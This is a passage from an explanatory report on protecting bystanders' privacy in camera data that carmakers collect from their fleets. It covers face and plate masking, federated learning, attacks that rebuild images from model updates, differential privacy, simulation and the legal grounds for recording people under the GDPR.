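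Next, the software selects which pixels to change. A tight outline preserves more of the scene for training but may leave an ear or a chin showing. *DRIVE-C* uses ellipses for faces and rectangles for plates. FM-ANONYMIZE fits a three-dimensional body model to each person and estimates which way the head is turned. If the head is turned less than 130 degrees from the camera, the program masks it from hair to chin with a small margin. Beyond that angle, only the back of the head is visible, so the program does not mask it.

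The last step is to blur, cover or replace the region. Blurring has to be strong. When Buettner and colleagues blurred faces lightly, a face-recognition program still matched about half of them to the originals, compared with about 4% under FM-ANONYMIZE's heavier blur. FM-ANONYMIZE fills plates with plain white, because someone might be able to reconstruct a blurred plate by combining several video frames.

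Replacement uses an image generator to paint a different face. FM-ANONYMIZE gives the generator the blurred head, a standard head model turned in the same direction, and the positions of points such as the eyes and shoulders. Using a standard model keeps the person's own facial shape out of the new picture. FM-ANONYMIZE also keeps each person's invented face the same from frame to frame.

A generated face can look like a stranger's and still let face-recognition software identify the person. *LDFA* (2023) describes an earlier generator for driving images. When Buettner and colleagues rebuilt it, the face-recognition program matched 65% of the faces in their own recordings to the originals, compared with 6% for FM-ANONYMIZE's generated faces. The rebuilt system missed some faces, but the program still matched 58% of those it replaced. The researchers were testing their own copy of a rival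 method, so the original might perform better.

### In the car or after upload

FM-ANONYMIZE takes about three seconds per frame on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, and another four seconds if it generates new heads. At thirty frames a second, a two-minute clip from one camera has 3,600 frames, so masking it would take three hours, or seven with generated heads. For the illustrative fleet, which sends 1.2 million such clips a year, masking one camera per car without generated heads would need about 410 cards running day and night. A large carmaker could afford that in a data centre.

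A car needs a masking program that uses much less computing power, since its computer also has to run the assistance functions. The masking doesn't have to be immediate, because the car can store an encrypted clip and mask it gradually before sending it. Buettner and colleagues plan to condense their program into a fast detector, which might suit a car better, but they haven't yet shown how much this would reduce accuracy.

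If the car masks a face successfully, the company never receives it, so employees, thieves and police can't get it from the company. But mistakes are permanent, so if the software blurs a cyclist's hand signal because it resembles a face, engineers can't recover the signal.

Masking after upload lets a company use slower, better software and redo the masking from the originals when a new version comes out. But this means the company has the originals on its servers, at least for a while. THI's *Datenschutz*, an information sheet for a driving research project at a university in Ingolstadt, limits the storage of raw video to 30 minutes.

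*BMD-45* (2026) masked its traffic-camera images much later, after volunteers had labelled the vehicles but before publication. Working with unmasked images helped the volunteers label small objects and similar types of vehicle. Masking at this stage protects people's privacy from the public but not from the labellers, and Tesla's customers lacked protection from labellers. BMW's arrangement since September, under which faces may stay uncovered until an employee plays the clip, gives better protection from staff, but BMW still has the originals.

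A company could also mask footage twice, quickly in the car and more thoroughly after upload. Most faces would be hidden before the footage left the car, and the second program would catch some that the first had missed. The second pass would help less if both programs tended to miss the same faces, such as those behind windscreens.

### How many faces stay uncovered

Recall is the share of faces or plates in a test set that a masking system finds and covers. Buettner and colleagues measured it on PP4AV, a public test set of 3,203 driving images with 3,597 faces and 7,787 plates. They also used 300 labelled images from their own recordings, made from a car and from a small vehicle on a bicycle lane. A face or plate counted as covered if the software masked at least 80% of the box around it.

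| Program | Faces, own recordings | Plates, own recordings | Faces, PP4AV | Plates, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-ANONYMIZE | 97.1% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 82.1% | 87.9% |
| deface | 96.6% | Masks faces only | 15.9% | Masks faces only |
| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% | 13.0% |

The researchers tuned FM-ANONYMIZE's thresholds on their own recordings and ran the other programs with default settings, so the first two columns favour FM-ANONYMIZE. They did not use PP4AV for tuning, so it is the better test of how FM-ANONYMIZE handles new images. Lowering EgoBlur's detection threshold substantially raised its recall on the researchers' recordings, to 59.9% for faces and 63.8% for plates.

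On those recordings, FM-ANONYMIZE blurred 339 faces and deface blurred 337, which is no real difference. But FM-ANONYMIZE was more precise, blurring 149 regions that contained no labelled face, compared with 414 for deface.

Scores for faces on PP4AV are low partly because its boxes surround the whole head, whereas most detectors mark only the face. Even after Buettner and colleagues enlarged every program's masks to compensate, deface located 84.8% of the faces but covered enough of the box in only 15.9%. Many of the people counted as missed may well have been unrecognisable.

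FM-ANONYMIZE failed to fully cover 80 faces in the PP4AV test set, mostly because of rules the researchers chose. They designed the program to skip faces smaller than about 8 by 8 pixels, which left 58 uncovered, and heads turned far away, which left another 12. Four faces were only partly covered. The remaining six cases were confusions over what counted as a face, and three of those were errors in the test set's labels.

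Ignoring tiny faces is reasonable if the concern is a stranger looking at the picture. Buettner and colleagues cite research in which people did no better than guessing when the eyes of an unfamiliar face were only ten pixels apart. They warn that their size limit does not guarantee anonymity against acquaintances or face-recognition software. Masking the tiny faces too would have raised recall to 98.8%, but it would also have increased the number of regions blurred by mistake from 6,439 to 34,638.

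### What the misses add up to

A recall of 97.8% for faces leaves 22,000 of every million visible faces unmasked, and a recall of 95.5% for plates leaves 45,000 of every million unmasked. BMW's notice gives no recall figure for its in-car masking, so its customers can't make the same calculation.

In a video, the same face appears many times. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for one second, or 30 frames, and the software has a separate 2.2% chance of missing the face in each frame. The chance that it covers the face every time is 0.978 multiplied by itself 30 times, about 51%. The chance that the face is exposed at least once is therefore

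1 − 0.978^30 ≈ 49%.

One clear frame can be enough for a face-recognition program, so this would be a poor result for a system with high recall.

Real misses aren't independent, though. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, and whatever caused a miss in one, such as a reflection on a windscreen, is usually still there in the next. The detector may never miss a person standing close to the camera in daylight.

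If 1,000 pedestrians each appear in 30 frames, or one second of video, software with 97.8% recall leaves about 660 of the 30,000 faces uncovered. If the misses are independent, they expose about 487 people, most of them in only one or two frames. If the software finds each person in either every frame or none, it exposes only 22 people, but for the whole second. Real results should fall between these extremes.

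Tracking helps with scattered misses. If the software finds a face in the tenth and twelfth frames, it can work out where the face must be in the eleventh and cover it. It can't do this for someone it never found. FM-ANONYMIZE reports recall for single frames and lists tracking as future work.

People who are hard to detect are the most likely to stay exposed. They include people partly hidden behind something, as a child running out between two parked vans is for at least a few frames. FM-ANONYMIZE handles such cases with a separate search for faces that don't belong to a visible body. Without that search, it missed 86 of the 349 faces in the researchers' own recordings, compared with 10 when the search was on.

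Carmakers could give a more useful figure than recall per frame by testing whole clips and counting the people whose faces were left visible in at least one frame. They could also report how large those faces were, because a visible face six pixels wide poses much less risk than one that fills a tenth of the picture.

### Training on masked images

To measure how much masking reduces accuracy, researchers train the same kind of network twice, once on original images and once on masked ones. They test both networks on unmasked images, because the cameras in a moving car record unmasked faces. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds more of the objects, locates them accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

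The best-known comparison is *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023). It used two sets of driving images, Cityscapes and BDD100K, to test finding people and tracing their outlines. It also used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, to test locating body points such as eyes and elbows.

| Training images | People, Cityscapes | People, BDD100K | Body points, COCO |
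|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| Blurred faces | 34.9 | 31.7 | 53.5 |
| Faces covered in grey | 34.9 | 31.4 | 52.0 |
| Generated faces | 35.0 | 31.6 | 60.6 |
| Blurred bodies | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Bodies covered in grey | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Generated bodies | 20.3 | 12.8 | 15.6 |

Masking faces made almost no difference on the driving images, mainly because the faces are so small. Most people and objects took up less than 1% of the picture. A face detector found faces for only a quarter of the people in Cityscapes and 7% of those in BDD100K, so most people in the "masked" training images were unchanged. The result is reassuring for typical street scenes, but it is weak evidence for scenes with a pedestrian two metres from the car.

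On COCO, where faces are larger and more people look at the camera, blurring lowered the score by nearly 12 points. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that the network learned to treat blur as a sign of a person, which misled it on unblurred faces. *LDFA* warns of the same problem in driving software. The problem can be severe when whole bodies are masked, since a network trained almost only on blurred pedestrians can hardly find real ones.

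Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval*, describe an earlier study of Cityscapes with less favourable results for faces. They report that Zhou and colleagues masked faces and plates in 2022 and found significant losses for pedestrians and other human categories with every method except generated replacements, while vehicle detection hardly suffered. Zhou's networks had to assign a category to every pixel, a somewhat different task, which may explain part of the disagreement.

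Later work mostly supports the more optimistic result for finding people. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) compared original images with versions in which faces were blurred or replaced by generated ones. Using two kinds of detector, it found no statistically significant loss for pedestrians, bicycles or vehicles. In *R-LiViT*, Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025) masked 5,122 faces, plates and other identifying details by hand in pictures of three German junctions, then trained three detectors on both the original and masked images. With masking, scores for finding people went from 37.65 to 37.55, from 34.59 to 34.67 and from 31.88 to 31.29. The last change was smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the original images. This was an easy test for masking because the camera stood 4.5 metres above the ground and most people were far away.

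Generated bodies have improved a lot since 2023. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) replaced people in part of COCO with generated ones and found no loss in a detector's ability to find people. In *Dataset Enhancement with Instance-Level Augmentations* (2024), replacing all the people in COCO, or all the cars, affected detection only marginally.

*StablePrivacy* (2026) extends replacement to video. Its test used MARS, a collection of videos for software that recognises the same pedestrian across different cameras. A network trained on videos with the people replaced ranked the right person first only 3% less often than one trained on the original videos.

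These are good results, but none of the three tests used typical driving images, in which many people are tiny. In BDD100K, 36% of the people took up less than 32 by 32 pixels, and Hukkelås and Lindseth's generator handled people that small badly. When they left the smallest people unmasked, the score rose from 12.8 to 19.9. A carmaker would have to repeat the comparison with a current generator on its own clips.

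Masking people can also make nearby objects harder for networks to detect. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's experiment, masking whole bodies made networks worse at finding bicycles and their riders, but not cars, buses or lorries. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that found larger drops in performance for objects that often appear with people. A training set for emergency braking needs to show bicycles accurately, so the mask should cover only the rider's head wherever possible.

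### Where a pedestrian is looking

A car also has to predict whether a pedestrian has noticed it or may step out. Masking faces could remove the evidence for that prediction without affecting the car's ability to detect the pedestrian.

Head direction may give a system much of the information it needs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues designed a network that predicts from head pose alone whether a pedestrian will cross, so it can still work when something hides the body. *A Modular Multimodal Architecture for Gaze Target Prediction* (2023) cites an experiment in which head and body pose were enough to predict whether people were making eye contact with a car's camera. According to the same paper, generated faces can change where a person seems to be looking.

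Buettner and colleagues measured how much of this information survives masking by running existing software on original and masked images and comparing its estimates. After blurring, the estimated direction of the head shifted by a median of 5.4 degrees in their own recordings and 9.9 degrees on PP4AV. With generated heads, the median shifts were 3.3 and 4.4 degrees. A shift of five or ten degrees often won't matter for deciding whether someone has looked towards the car, but half of the shifts were larger than these medians.

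Blurring did much more damage to the points on the head, such as the eyes and nose. A score of 100 means the software gives the same answer as before masking. In the researchers' recordings, these points scored 22.1 after blurring and 69.7 with generated heads. On PP4AV, they scored 11.7 and 54.2. Blurring would remove most of the information used by software that relies on the eyes.

Without the head model and body points as guidance, the generated heads in the researchers' recordings were off by 13.9 degrees, more than twice the error from blurring. This could harm training, because a realistic face pointing the wrong way would teach a network that people looking at the car step out in front of it, whereas a network can learn to work without the information that blurring removes.

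In *Swapping Faces, Saving Features*, Farouk and Elias (2026) try to avoid this problem. They built a five-stage process that swaps pedestrians' faces while keeping the facial attributes needed to predict their intentions and paths. They chose the program Roop over Ghost-v2 for the swap.

These studies show how masking changes an image, but a training test would give stronger evidence of how it affects a trained model. A direct test would be to train three models to predict whether pedestrians will cross, one on original faces, one on blurred faces and one on generated faces, then compare them on new pedestrians close to the car. The test should also include a model given only head and body pose. If it did as well as the one trained on original faces, developers would have little reason to collect faces.

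### A regulator and a carmaker disagree

The data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony has taken the view that developers must collect real images because pixelated ones would not train driving systems properly, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. The firm's summary is undated, but a document from the state parliament, the Landtag Niedersachsen, shows that the authority's report for 2019 had a section on developing automated vehicles. The view may therefore be older than most of the experiments described here. BMW evidently thought otherwise in April 2026, when its cars began masking faces and plates in clips that the company still expected to improve its assistance functions.

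The authority and BMW may have been thinking of different kinds of images. If "pixelated" means reducing a whole person or scene to coarse squares, the results for blurred bodies strongly support the authority. If it means blurring only faces and plates, the results for finding pedestrians mostly support BMW. Neither side has strong evidence yet on predicting a pedestrian's next step.

BMW has since moved towards the authority's position by allowing unaltered video to leave the car. BMW could settle much of the question by training the same functions on masked and unmasked clips and publishing how they compare. If emergency braking performed equally well with both, BMW would have no good reason to collect uncovered faces for that function. If masking only made it harder to predict when people will cross the road, BMW could keep masking customers' clips and study faces with paid volunteers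 on a test track or in staged street scenes. The car could also estimate each person's head direction before masking and send it as a number with the clip, but engineers could not then check the estimate against the face.

### What a perfect mask leaves visible

BMW says its data "usually" no longer allow conclusions about identifiable people. Even if its software covered every face and plate, acquaintances could still recognise people, as Grillo's colleagues did. Hukkelås and Lindseth list gait, clothing, ears and body shape among the features that can make a person recognisable when their face is masked.

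Computers can use such features too. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) found that blurring faces had a surprisingly small effect on software that matches pictures of the same person. Such software could help someone link several recordings of a woman on her way to the station, although a change of clothes would make this harder.

Hiding faces and number plates also leaves the place, the time and any lettering in the data. Buettner and colleagues point out that taxi numbers, company names and phone numbers on vans can also identify people. Their program can look for such lettering if given the additional prompt "text", which found company names in their vehicle images. Covering the lettering would remove little training value, because a car needs to recognise a van but not to know who owns it. The car does have to read road signs, so the software must either search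 for text only on vehicles, as FM-ANONYMIZE does, or distinguish traffic signs from shop signs.

Masking the whole body removes more information, but group inference can still succeed, as it did with food vendors in New York. Franchi and colleagues add that Nexar's full-body blur makes pictures of crowded streets less useful, and call this an open problem. Zhang and Zhao (2025) say in *More effort is needed to protect pedestrian privacy* that existing methods generally either protect pedestrians too little or make the data less useful. Replacing real bodies with generated ones may ease that conflict, because the software could change a person's clothes as well as their face. But if it replaces a traffic officer's neon vest with an ordinary jacket, the car loses the clue that it should obey the officer's hand signals.

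## Training with less raw data leaving the car

Even perfect masking leaves the street, the time and much of the scene in a clip. A carmaker can reduce what it collects in four other ways. The car can send a short description of the road or do part of the training itself. The developer can add random noise that hides what any one car contributed, or train on computer-generated scenes.

### Descriptions instead of pictures

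Mobileye's mapping project is the largest example of the first method. Software in the car picks out lane markings, kerbs, traffic signs and telephone poles and converts them into coordinates. Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* (2019) puts the resulting data at about 200 megabytes per car in a typical year of North American driving. Before sending a packet of this data, the car reports which stretch of road it has driven, and the server accepts or declines the packet depending on how much data it has recently received for that road.

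The server probably declines much of the data that cars offer. Mobileye collected data from 34.5 billion miles of driving in 2025, or about 4,300 miles for each of its 8 million cars. That is roughly a third of the driving needed to produce 200 megabytes. Cars that joined during the year also lower the average.

The car leaves out a random distance at the start and end of each trip. If it always cut off the first 500 metres, its recorded trips would begin on a circle with the driver's home at the centre.

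Mobileye gave two reasons for the design in *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021). Pictures of bystanders never leave the car, and the company avoids the cost of transmitting them. The data sent from the car can still describe people as a group. Consumer Reports described Mobileye maps on which groups of cyclists glowed along bike routes, and the company named law enforcement among its potential customers. Police might also work out a driver's daily patterns by combining the map data with databases they already had. Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that the risk was relatively low if the data only helped decide where to put traffic lights, and if the company never released the data and deleted it after a time.

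Of the four methods, this is the only one that carmakers clearly use at scale with data from customers' cars. Mobileye has gathered 91.5 billion miles of road data since 2018 and estimates that the data covers more than 95% of the main roads in the United States and in Europe. Volkswagen Group uses such data for maps that help cars stay in their lane on roads without markings.

The method suits maps because a map needs only the positions of things that the software already recognises. If one car places a stop sign half a metre too far to the left, readings from other cars will correct it. But if the software mistakes a half-hidden child for part of a parked van, the description contains only a van, and engineers need the picture to find the mistake and draw the correct box.

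Mobileye's own practice supports this. It keeps a huge video archive in addition to the map data to develop its image recognition, and uses thousands of outside workers to label the clips. Volkswagen also wants camera images for its assistance functions, although it already has the map data.

Descriptions are also hard to reuse. If Mobileye wanted to map parking bays for electric scooters, and its packets had never included them, it would have to update the software in the cars and wait for people to drive the roads again. With stored video, it could search the old recordings.

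### Training inside the cars

In federated learning, each car computes an update on its own data and sends the update instead of the data. The usual way to combine the updates is federated averaging:

w(t+1) = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the network's adjustable numbers after car k trains it, n_k is the number of training images in that car, and n is the total across all participating cars. The weighted average, w(t+1), gives the network's adjustable numbers for the next round.

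Suppose cars A, B and C hold 100, 300 and 600 images. The server sends all three the same network, in which one adjustable number is 0.50. After each car trains the network on its own images, that number is 0.60 in car A, 0.40 in car B and 0.70 in car C. The cars send their versions back, and the server averages them, weighting each car by its share of the images. The new number is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. The server does the same for every other adjustable number in the network, sends out the result, and the next round begins.

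The recordings stay in the cars, so employees can't pass them around and a thief who breaks into the company's servers won't find them. However, an update can be larger than the clip it replaces. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, 2025) tested several object detectors, one of which has 68 million adjustable numbers. At four bytes each, that is about 273 megabytes per car per round. Consumer Reports puts high-quality video at just over a gigabyte an hour, so a two-minute clip from one camera takes up about 35 megabytes. Federated learning reduces the amount of data sent when cars would otherwise upload hours of video, but it might increase that amount when they would otherwise send only a few selected clips. Developers can shrink the updates, usually with some loss of accuracy.

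### Labels, computing power and uneven data

When a car saves a clip of a child running into the road, it has no human annotator to draw a box around the child. For some tasks, the label can come from the recording, such as which path the driver took or whether the car in the next lane cut in. For recognising objects, the car could use its own software's guesses as labels, but it would then train on any mistakes in them. Cherukuri and colleagues avoided the problem by using public datasets that people had already labelled.

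Training also needs much more computing power than driving. In tests on a data-centre processor, training three of the four detectors took about 8 to 66 gigabytes of memory, depending on image size and how many images were processed at once, and drew 250 to 375 watts. The fourth needed up to 93 gigabytes. Smaller images reduce the load but also the accuracy. One detector's average precision on varied street scenes fell from 66.7 to 41.2 out of 100 when the images were 320 pixels wide instead of 960.

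An electric car could train a model while parked and charging. Eight hours of training at 350 watts would use 2.8 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive perhaps 15 kilometres, so memory and speed are bigger obstacles than electricity.

*FLAD* (2025), which proposes a federated system for driving software, notes that a car may leave network coverage before a training round ends, and that the set of available cars keeps changing. The server can avoid waiting by using each update as it arrives. In tests by Cherukuri and colleagues, however, this lowered one detector's score from 61.5 to 45.7 because the fastest participants dominated the result.

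Each car sees only its own roads, and some cars hardly ever drive at night. A detector trained by simulated cars with only daytime images scored 62.5 by day and 51.3 at night. Small amounts of data per car are also a problem, and a car that saves one clip a month would have very little to train on. With a dataset divided evenly among 60 simulated cars, the score was 69.7. Giving each car five portions that overlapped with its neighbours' raised the score to 88.1, although part of that gain may have come from training on each image several times per round.

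Cherukuri and colleagues report that federated training matched or beat central training, scoring 87.5 to central training's 81.6 on one dataset, for example. The comparison is unfair to central training because it went through the images 10 times, while the federated cars went through theirs 30 times.

### How well federated networks drive

*FedE2E* (Lian and López, 2026) tested federated networks by having them drive in simulation. Each of four simulated towns represented an organisation with 72,000 to 126,000 training examples. The networks learned from camera images and the recorded steering, throttle and brake, so nobody had to label the data. They then drove 220 simulated routes, and the score, out of 100, combined route completion with penalties for violations.

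| How the network was trained | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Data from all four towns in one place | 63.30 |
| Data from one town, best result | 50.01 |
| Federated averaging, one round | 7.05 |
| Federated averaging, five rounds | 58.54 |
| FedE2E, one round | 55.85 |
| FedE2E, five rounds | 60.35 |

Averaging the networks only once gave very poor results. Networks trained separately can store similar knowledge in different ways, so the average of two working networks may not work at all. After five rounds of averaging, the combined network reached 92% of the centrally trained network's score and clearly beat every network trained on data from a single town.

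FedE2E combines the networks differently. The server runs its own recordings through each network and trains a new one to reproduce their combined internal signals, giving more weight where they agree. This helps, but someone still has to collect raw recordings centrally for the server. In the main test, these made up about a quarter of all the data.

These results are encouraging for a few organisations that each have a lot of data, but they show much less about training across a million cars with a handful of clips each. Even the centrally trained network, the standard for comparison, completed only 29% of the routes successfully.

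NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system that NVIDIA built because privacy laws restrict sending data abroad. It connects two training systems in different countries, and the server collects updates from one at a time instead of averaging them. The system had run in production for over a year and produced a dozen models, most of them as good as or better than those trained in one country. The recordings have already left the cars before this training starts, so the system protects bystanders from having their data sent to another country but not from the original collection.

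Federated training in the cars themselves is mostly experimental. In *From Pilot to Production*, David Solooki writes that most transport projects remain pilots and rarely reach production across a whole fleet. Solooki works for Rhino Federated Computing, which installs such systems, and would presumably prefer to report more success. In July 2026, SNS JU, an EU research body, still listed one use in connected vehicles as a proof of concept (*Proof of concept (PoC) of use of federated learning in connected vehicles*, 2026).

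### Rebuilding pictures from updates

An update depends on the images that produced it, so an attacker who has the update may be able to reconstruct them. The attacker starts with a random image, computes the update it would produce, and compares that with the real update. The attacker then changes the image slightly to bring the two updates closer together, and repeats this thousands of times. If the attack works, the final image resembles the one recorded by the car.

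Early demonstrations of the attack used small, simple networks. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three object detectors, the kind of network a car uses. The attack failed on all three when they trained in the normal way, even though the researchers gave the attacker the correct labels. One became vulnerable when the cars trained it with a setting meant for finished networks, in which the network scales its internal signals by stored averages instead of averages from the current images. The researchers consider reconstruction improbable in modern systems, even from an update based on a single image.

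Using more data for each update also makes the attack harder. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the attacker's error. Part of that limit grows with the square root of the number of images and of their resolution, so at the same resolution it is four times as large for 16 images as for one. Training for several steps before sending an update makes the attack harder still.

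Valadi and colleagues left out two stronger attacks, and a carmaker is unusually well placed to carry out both. In the first, the attacker searches only among the pictures an image generator can produce, a much smaller set than all possible pictures (*Breaking the Privacy Promise*, 2026). A carmaker can train a generator on its archive of street scenes, while a hospital's partner may have no suitable one. Guo and colleagues found that some of these attacks recover only a picture with similar content, which might show a child at a school gate but not the actual child.

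In the second attack, the server alters the network it sends out so that updates reveal more. Guo and colleagues regard this as impractical because participants can inspect the network and notice the change. But in a car, the manufacturer usually writes the software that would inspect it, so drivers would need an outside auditor to check the network for them.

Regulators have taken the risk of leaks seriously. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict hospital readmissions. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that someone might be able to reconstruct private information from the model updates, and the providers did not extend the project. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as its users assess the risks.

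### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the updates without access to any single one. One version uses secret sharing, which is among the techniques described in *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (Yuca, Matyunin and colleagues, 2025). Each car splits its update into random-looking parts and sends them to different servers.

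In the example above, the weighted contributions of cars A, B and C are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.42. Car A splits its 0.06 into 0.91 and −0.85, car B splits its 0.12 into −0.30 and 0.42, and car C splits its 0.42 into 0.25 and 0.17. The first server adds the first parts and gets 0.86, and the second server adds the second parts and gets −0.26. These two sums add up to 0.60, the correct average, although neither server has seen any car's contribution.

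This works only if the servers don't pool the parts, so an independent organisation should run one of them. If a carmaker ran both, people would have to trust it again. The number of cars also matters, because a sum of three updates hides each one far less well than a sum of 10,000. Because nobody can inspect individual updates, engineers will find it harder to notice a car whose dirty camera is spoiling the training.

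Homomorphic encryption is an alternative that lets computers add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Yuca and colleagues warn that it takes a lot of computing and that the encrypted data can be several times larger than the original, which is a serious drawback when an update already takes up 273 megabytes.

### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates but doesn't prevent the finished network from revealing something about one of them. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit's data, such as one car's, can change a published result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one unit's data. Let M be a procedure with some randomness that turns a dataset into a result, such as a trained network. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

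P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ.

A small ε (epsilon) means strong protection. With ε = 0.1, a car's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, and with ε = 1 by at most 2.72. The small number δ (delta) allows for rare cases that exceed this limit.

In federated learning, developers can achieve differential privacy by shrinking any update above a maximum size and adding random noise to the sum of the updates. The noise does not have to grow with the fleet, so it is a hundred times smaller in an average over 100,000 cars than in one over 1,000, and larger fleets lose less accuracy. The protection weakens each time a company publishes a new result from the same cars' data. For example, if a company releases twelve monthly versions of a model, each with ε = 1, their combined ε can be as high as 12.

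Limiting what one car can contribute also limits what the network can learn from that car. This is a serious drawback for fleet data collection, whose main purpose is to find rare events. If only two cars have filmed a mattress falling off a lorry, the procedure has to obscure that event with noise, much as it would a private detail.

Each car could instead add noise to its data before sending it, which would protect people's privacy even from the carmaker. Yuca and colleagues cite earlier work on why this is difficult with vehicle data. A car records many related measurements, and noise strong enough to hide them all also destroys the relationships between them. A camera image with that much noise would probably be useless.

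*Our Cars Can Talk* (2025) recommends using differential privacy and secure aggregation for federated learning in vehicles. The public accounts of BMW's, Volkswagen's and Tesla's programmes discussed above do not mention differential privacy.

### One driver, twenty cameras

Differential privacy protects different people depending on the unit of data it is applied to. If the unit is a car, it protects the driver well, because nearly all the data about a driver's journeys come from one car. It can protect bystanders less well, because the same bystander may appear in recordings from many cars.

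Suppose the carmaker chooses δ = 0 and ε = 1 per car, and 20 cars have recorded a woman on her way to the station. To see what she is guaranteed, compare the real dataset with one in which none of the 20 cars recorded her. Change the cars' data one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a result by up to e, so after 20 changes

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^20 P[M(D′) in S].

Her guarantee is only ε = 20, which allows a result to be up to e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely with her data as without it. A one in a billion chance could become almost one in two. This is the worst case, and the network may reveal nothing about her. But a limit that loose guarantees her almost nothing, while the driver of each car keeps the full protection of ε = 1.

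To give her the same protection, the carmaker would have to lower ε to 0.05 per car. With the simplest kind of noise, that means adding 20 times as much. The carmaker would also need to know that no more than 20 cars had recorded her. Counting those cars would require recognising her in every clip, which would be a worse intrusion than the one the carmaker was trying to prevent.

The carmaker could choose a different unit, such as all recordings from one street in one month. That would help people who are recorded mostly on their own street much more than someone who walks through fifteen streets to work. It would also require adding more noise, or using fewer clips from busy streets, where many cars record.

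Whatever the unit, differential privacy's guarantee covers only the published result. If the cars upload their clips and the carmaker applies differential privacy during training, employees and police can still access the clips. It also does not prevent group inference, since a map of where delivery workers gather hardly changes when one of them is missing.

### Generated and simulated scenes

Simulation is most advanced in planning, the part of the software that decides when to brake, turn or give way. In January 2026 Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, told investors that the company trains its planning software in simulators that can run a billion hours of driving overnight. The simulated road users learn by driving among one another, on road layouts that can come from Mobileye's crowd-sourced maps. Shashua argued that even a large fleet might not record enough examples for planning,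 because each car's actions change what the others do next.

Those billion simulated hours contain no real people's faces, but they also can't be used to train a network to recognise faces or bicycles. When Mobileye transfers the planning software to a real car, it has to allow for errors in its recognition software, and it presumably needs real recordings to identify them.

Computer-generated images have a great advantage for training recognition: the labels are free and accurate, because the program that places a child between two vans also sets the child's exact position. Experiments with generated pedestrians in masked images are encouraging, but most replaced only the people and kept the real scene, so they are weaker evidence that a carmaker could do without images of real streets altogether.

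Volkswagen considers data from real driving "significantly more practical" than tests with prototypes or simulations. It said this while asking customers for their recordings, so the statement is weak evidence on its own. Mobileye's practice is better evidence, because the company has very fast simulators and still spends heavily on storing and labelling an enormous archive of real clips.

In 2026, a carmaker can plausibly use artificial scenes to replace much of the recorded driving it would otherwise need for planning and some of the rare scenes it would need for recognition. It still needs real recordings to discover dangers that nobody has thought to simulate, and to check that software trained on artificial scenes works on actual roads. Checking takes far fewer clips than training, and a company fleet could record many of them.

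Scene generators also need recordings to train on. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, trained its generator GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of driving in London, which must have included many bystanders. That is little compared with years of collection from customers' cars, and one generator can supply training scenes for many later systems.

A generator may also memorise some of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, with the captions of 350,000 pictures that appeared many times in its training data, and recovered about a hundred near-copies. That is a tiny share, even though they had chosen the pictures most likely to be copied. But repetition is common in fleet recordings, because cars pass the same front doors and parked vans every day. BMW's use of GPS positions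 to avoid collecting the same junction repeatedly should reduce this risk, although the positions create a separate privacy risk.

Differential privacy could limit how much a generator memorises from one car, but it would only weakly protect a house that 20 cars have filmed, as with the woman on her way to the station. Even if the carmaker deletes the clips after training, the generator may still be able to reproduce some of them. The carmaker can check for copies by comparing generated scenes with the original clips, but it has to do this before deleting the originals.

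## Legal grounds for recording people who never agreed

A carmaker that still needs real recordings needs a legal ground for processing the data of the people in them. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds, including consent. In BMW's programme the driver consents, but BMW relies on legitimate interest for the camera recordings. This ground allows a company to process personal data without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh its own. Volkswagen uses the same ground for people outside its cars, according to its German privacy notice, *Datenschutzerklärung zur Entwicklung von Fahrsystemen zur Steigerung der allgemeinen Verkehrssicherheit*.

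A carmaker cannot ask everyone at a zebra crossing for consent as the car approaches. Drivers' right to choose may also come from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive. Its Article 5(3) generally requires consent before a company reads information stored on a user's device, and in 2021 the EU's data protection authorities took the view that a connected car can be such a device. The European carmakers' association disputes this for vehicles that transmit data, as Sella-Villa (2026), an American law professor, notes in *The Third-Party Privacy Problem*. The directive gives pedestrians no similar choice, because the car does not read any device of theirs.

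Both companies accept that the clips may contain personal data, since they cite a legal ground for recording them. Regulators have reached the same view about other car sensors. Sella-Villa cites a 2022 report in which the authority of Baden-Württemberg found that the outward-facing sensors of a Mercedes system initially capture personal data. Sweden's authority has found that even lidar measurements can be personal data.

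### The three-part test applied to one clip

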